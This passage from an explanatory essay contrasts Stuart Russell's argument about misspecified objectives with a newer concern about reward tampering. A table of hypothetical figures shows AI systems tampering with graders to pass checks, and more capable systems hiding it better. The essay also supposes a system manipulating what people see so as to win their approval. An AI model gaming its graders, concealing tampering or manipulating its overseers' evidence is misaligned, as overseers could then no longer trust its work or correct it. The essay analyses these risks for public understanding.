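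| | Honest work passes | Graders notice tampering | Tampering succeeds | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 70% | 20% | 80% | Tampering |
| Same machine, better graders | 70% | 50% | 50% | Honest work |
| More capable machine | 85% | 10% | 90% | Tampering |

The company hires better graders and the problem goes away. Then it builds a more capable machine, which does better honest work but is also better at hiding its tampering, so tampering becomes worthwhile again. If the new machine tampers every time, the graders catch it in 10 cases out of 100, half as many as with the first machine, and may conclude that things have improved.

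This is recognisably Russell's argument. The score is a misspecified objective, greater ability makes the mistake worse, and a repair that works on one machine fails on the next. But the people in Russell's stories forget something, and Midas could have avoided his fate by wishing more carefully. The company in this example knows exactly that it wants software that works, but it can't measure that reliably, and a longer list of goals would not help. Michael Cohen had given MPs a similar warning in January 2023, with his example of the dog and the treats.

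Christiano's version is open to the same dispute as Cohen's. A machine that earns rewards by tampering may come to want high scores, or it may only learn to cut corners, which falls far short of a takeover. Forbes Australia reported his forecast as a judgement, and he may be wrong about three years even if he is right about the grading.

The new version poses a bigger problem for Russell's remedy than for his diagnosis. Russell wanted machines to treat human behaviour as evidence of what people want. A machine that has learned to please graders has an incentive to manipulate that evidence, because it is rewarded for their approval. It could always defer to people while making sure they saw only what would satisfy them.

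Russell had been calmer about the timing, telling Steven Pinker in 2020 that early warnings would probably prompt people to act before it was too late. Britain's MPs described warnings of that kind in a November 2026 report, in which they also found that ministers had no power to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model.
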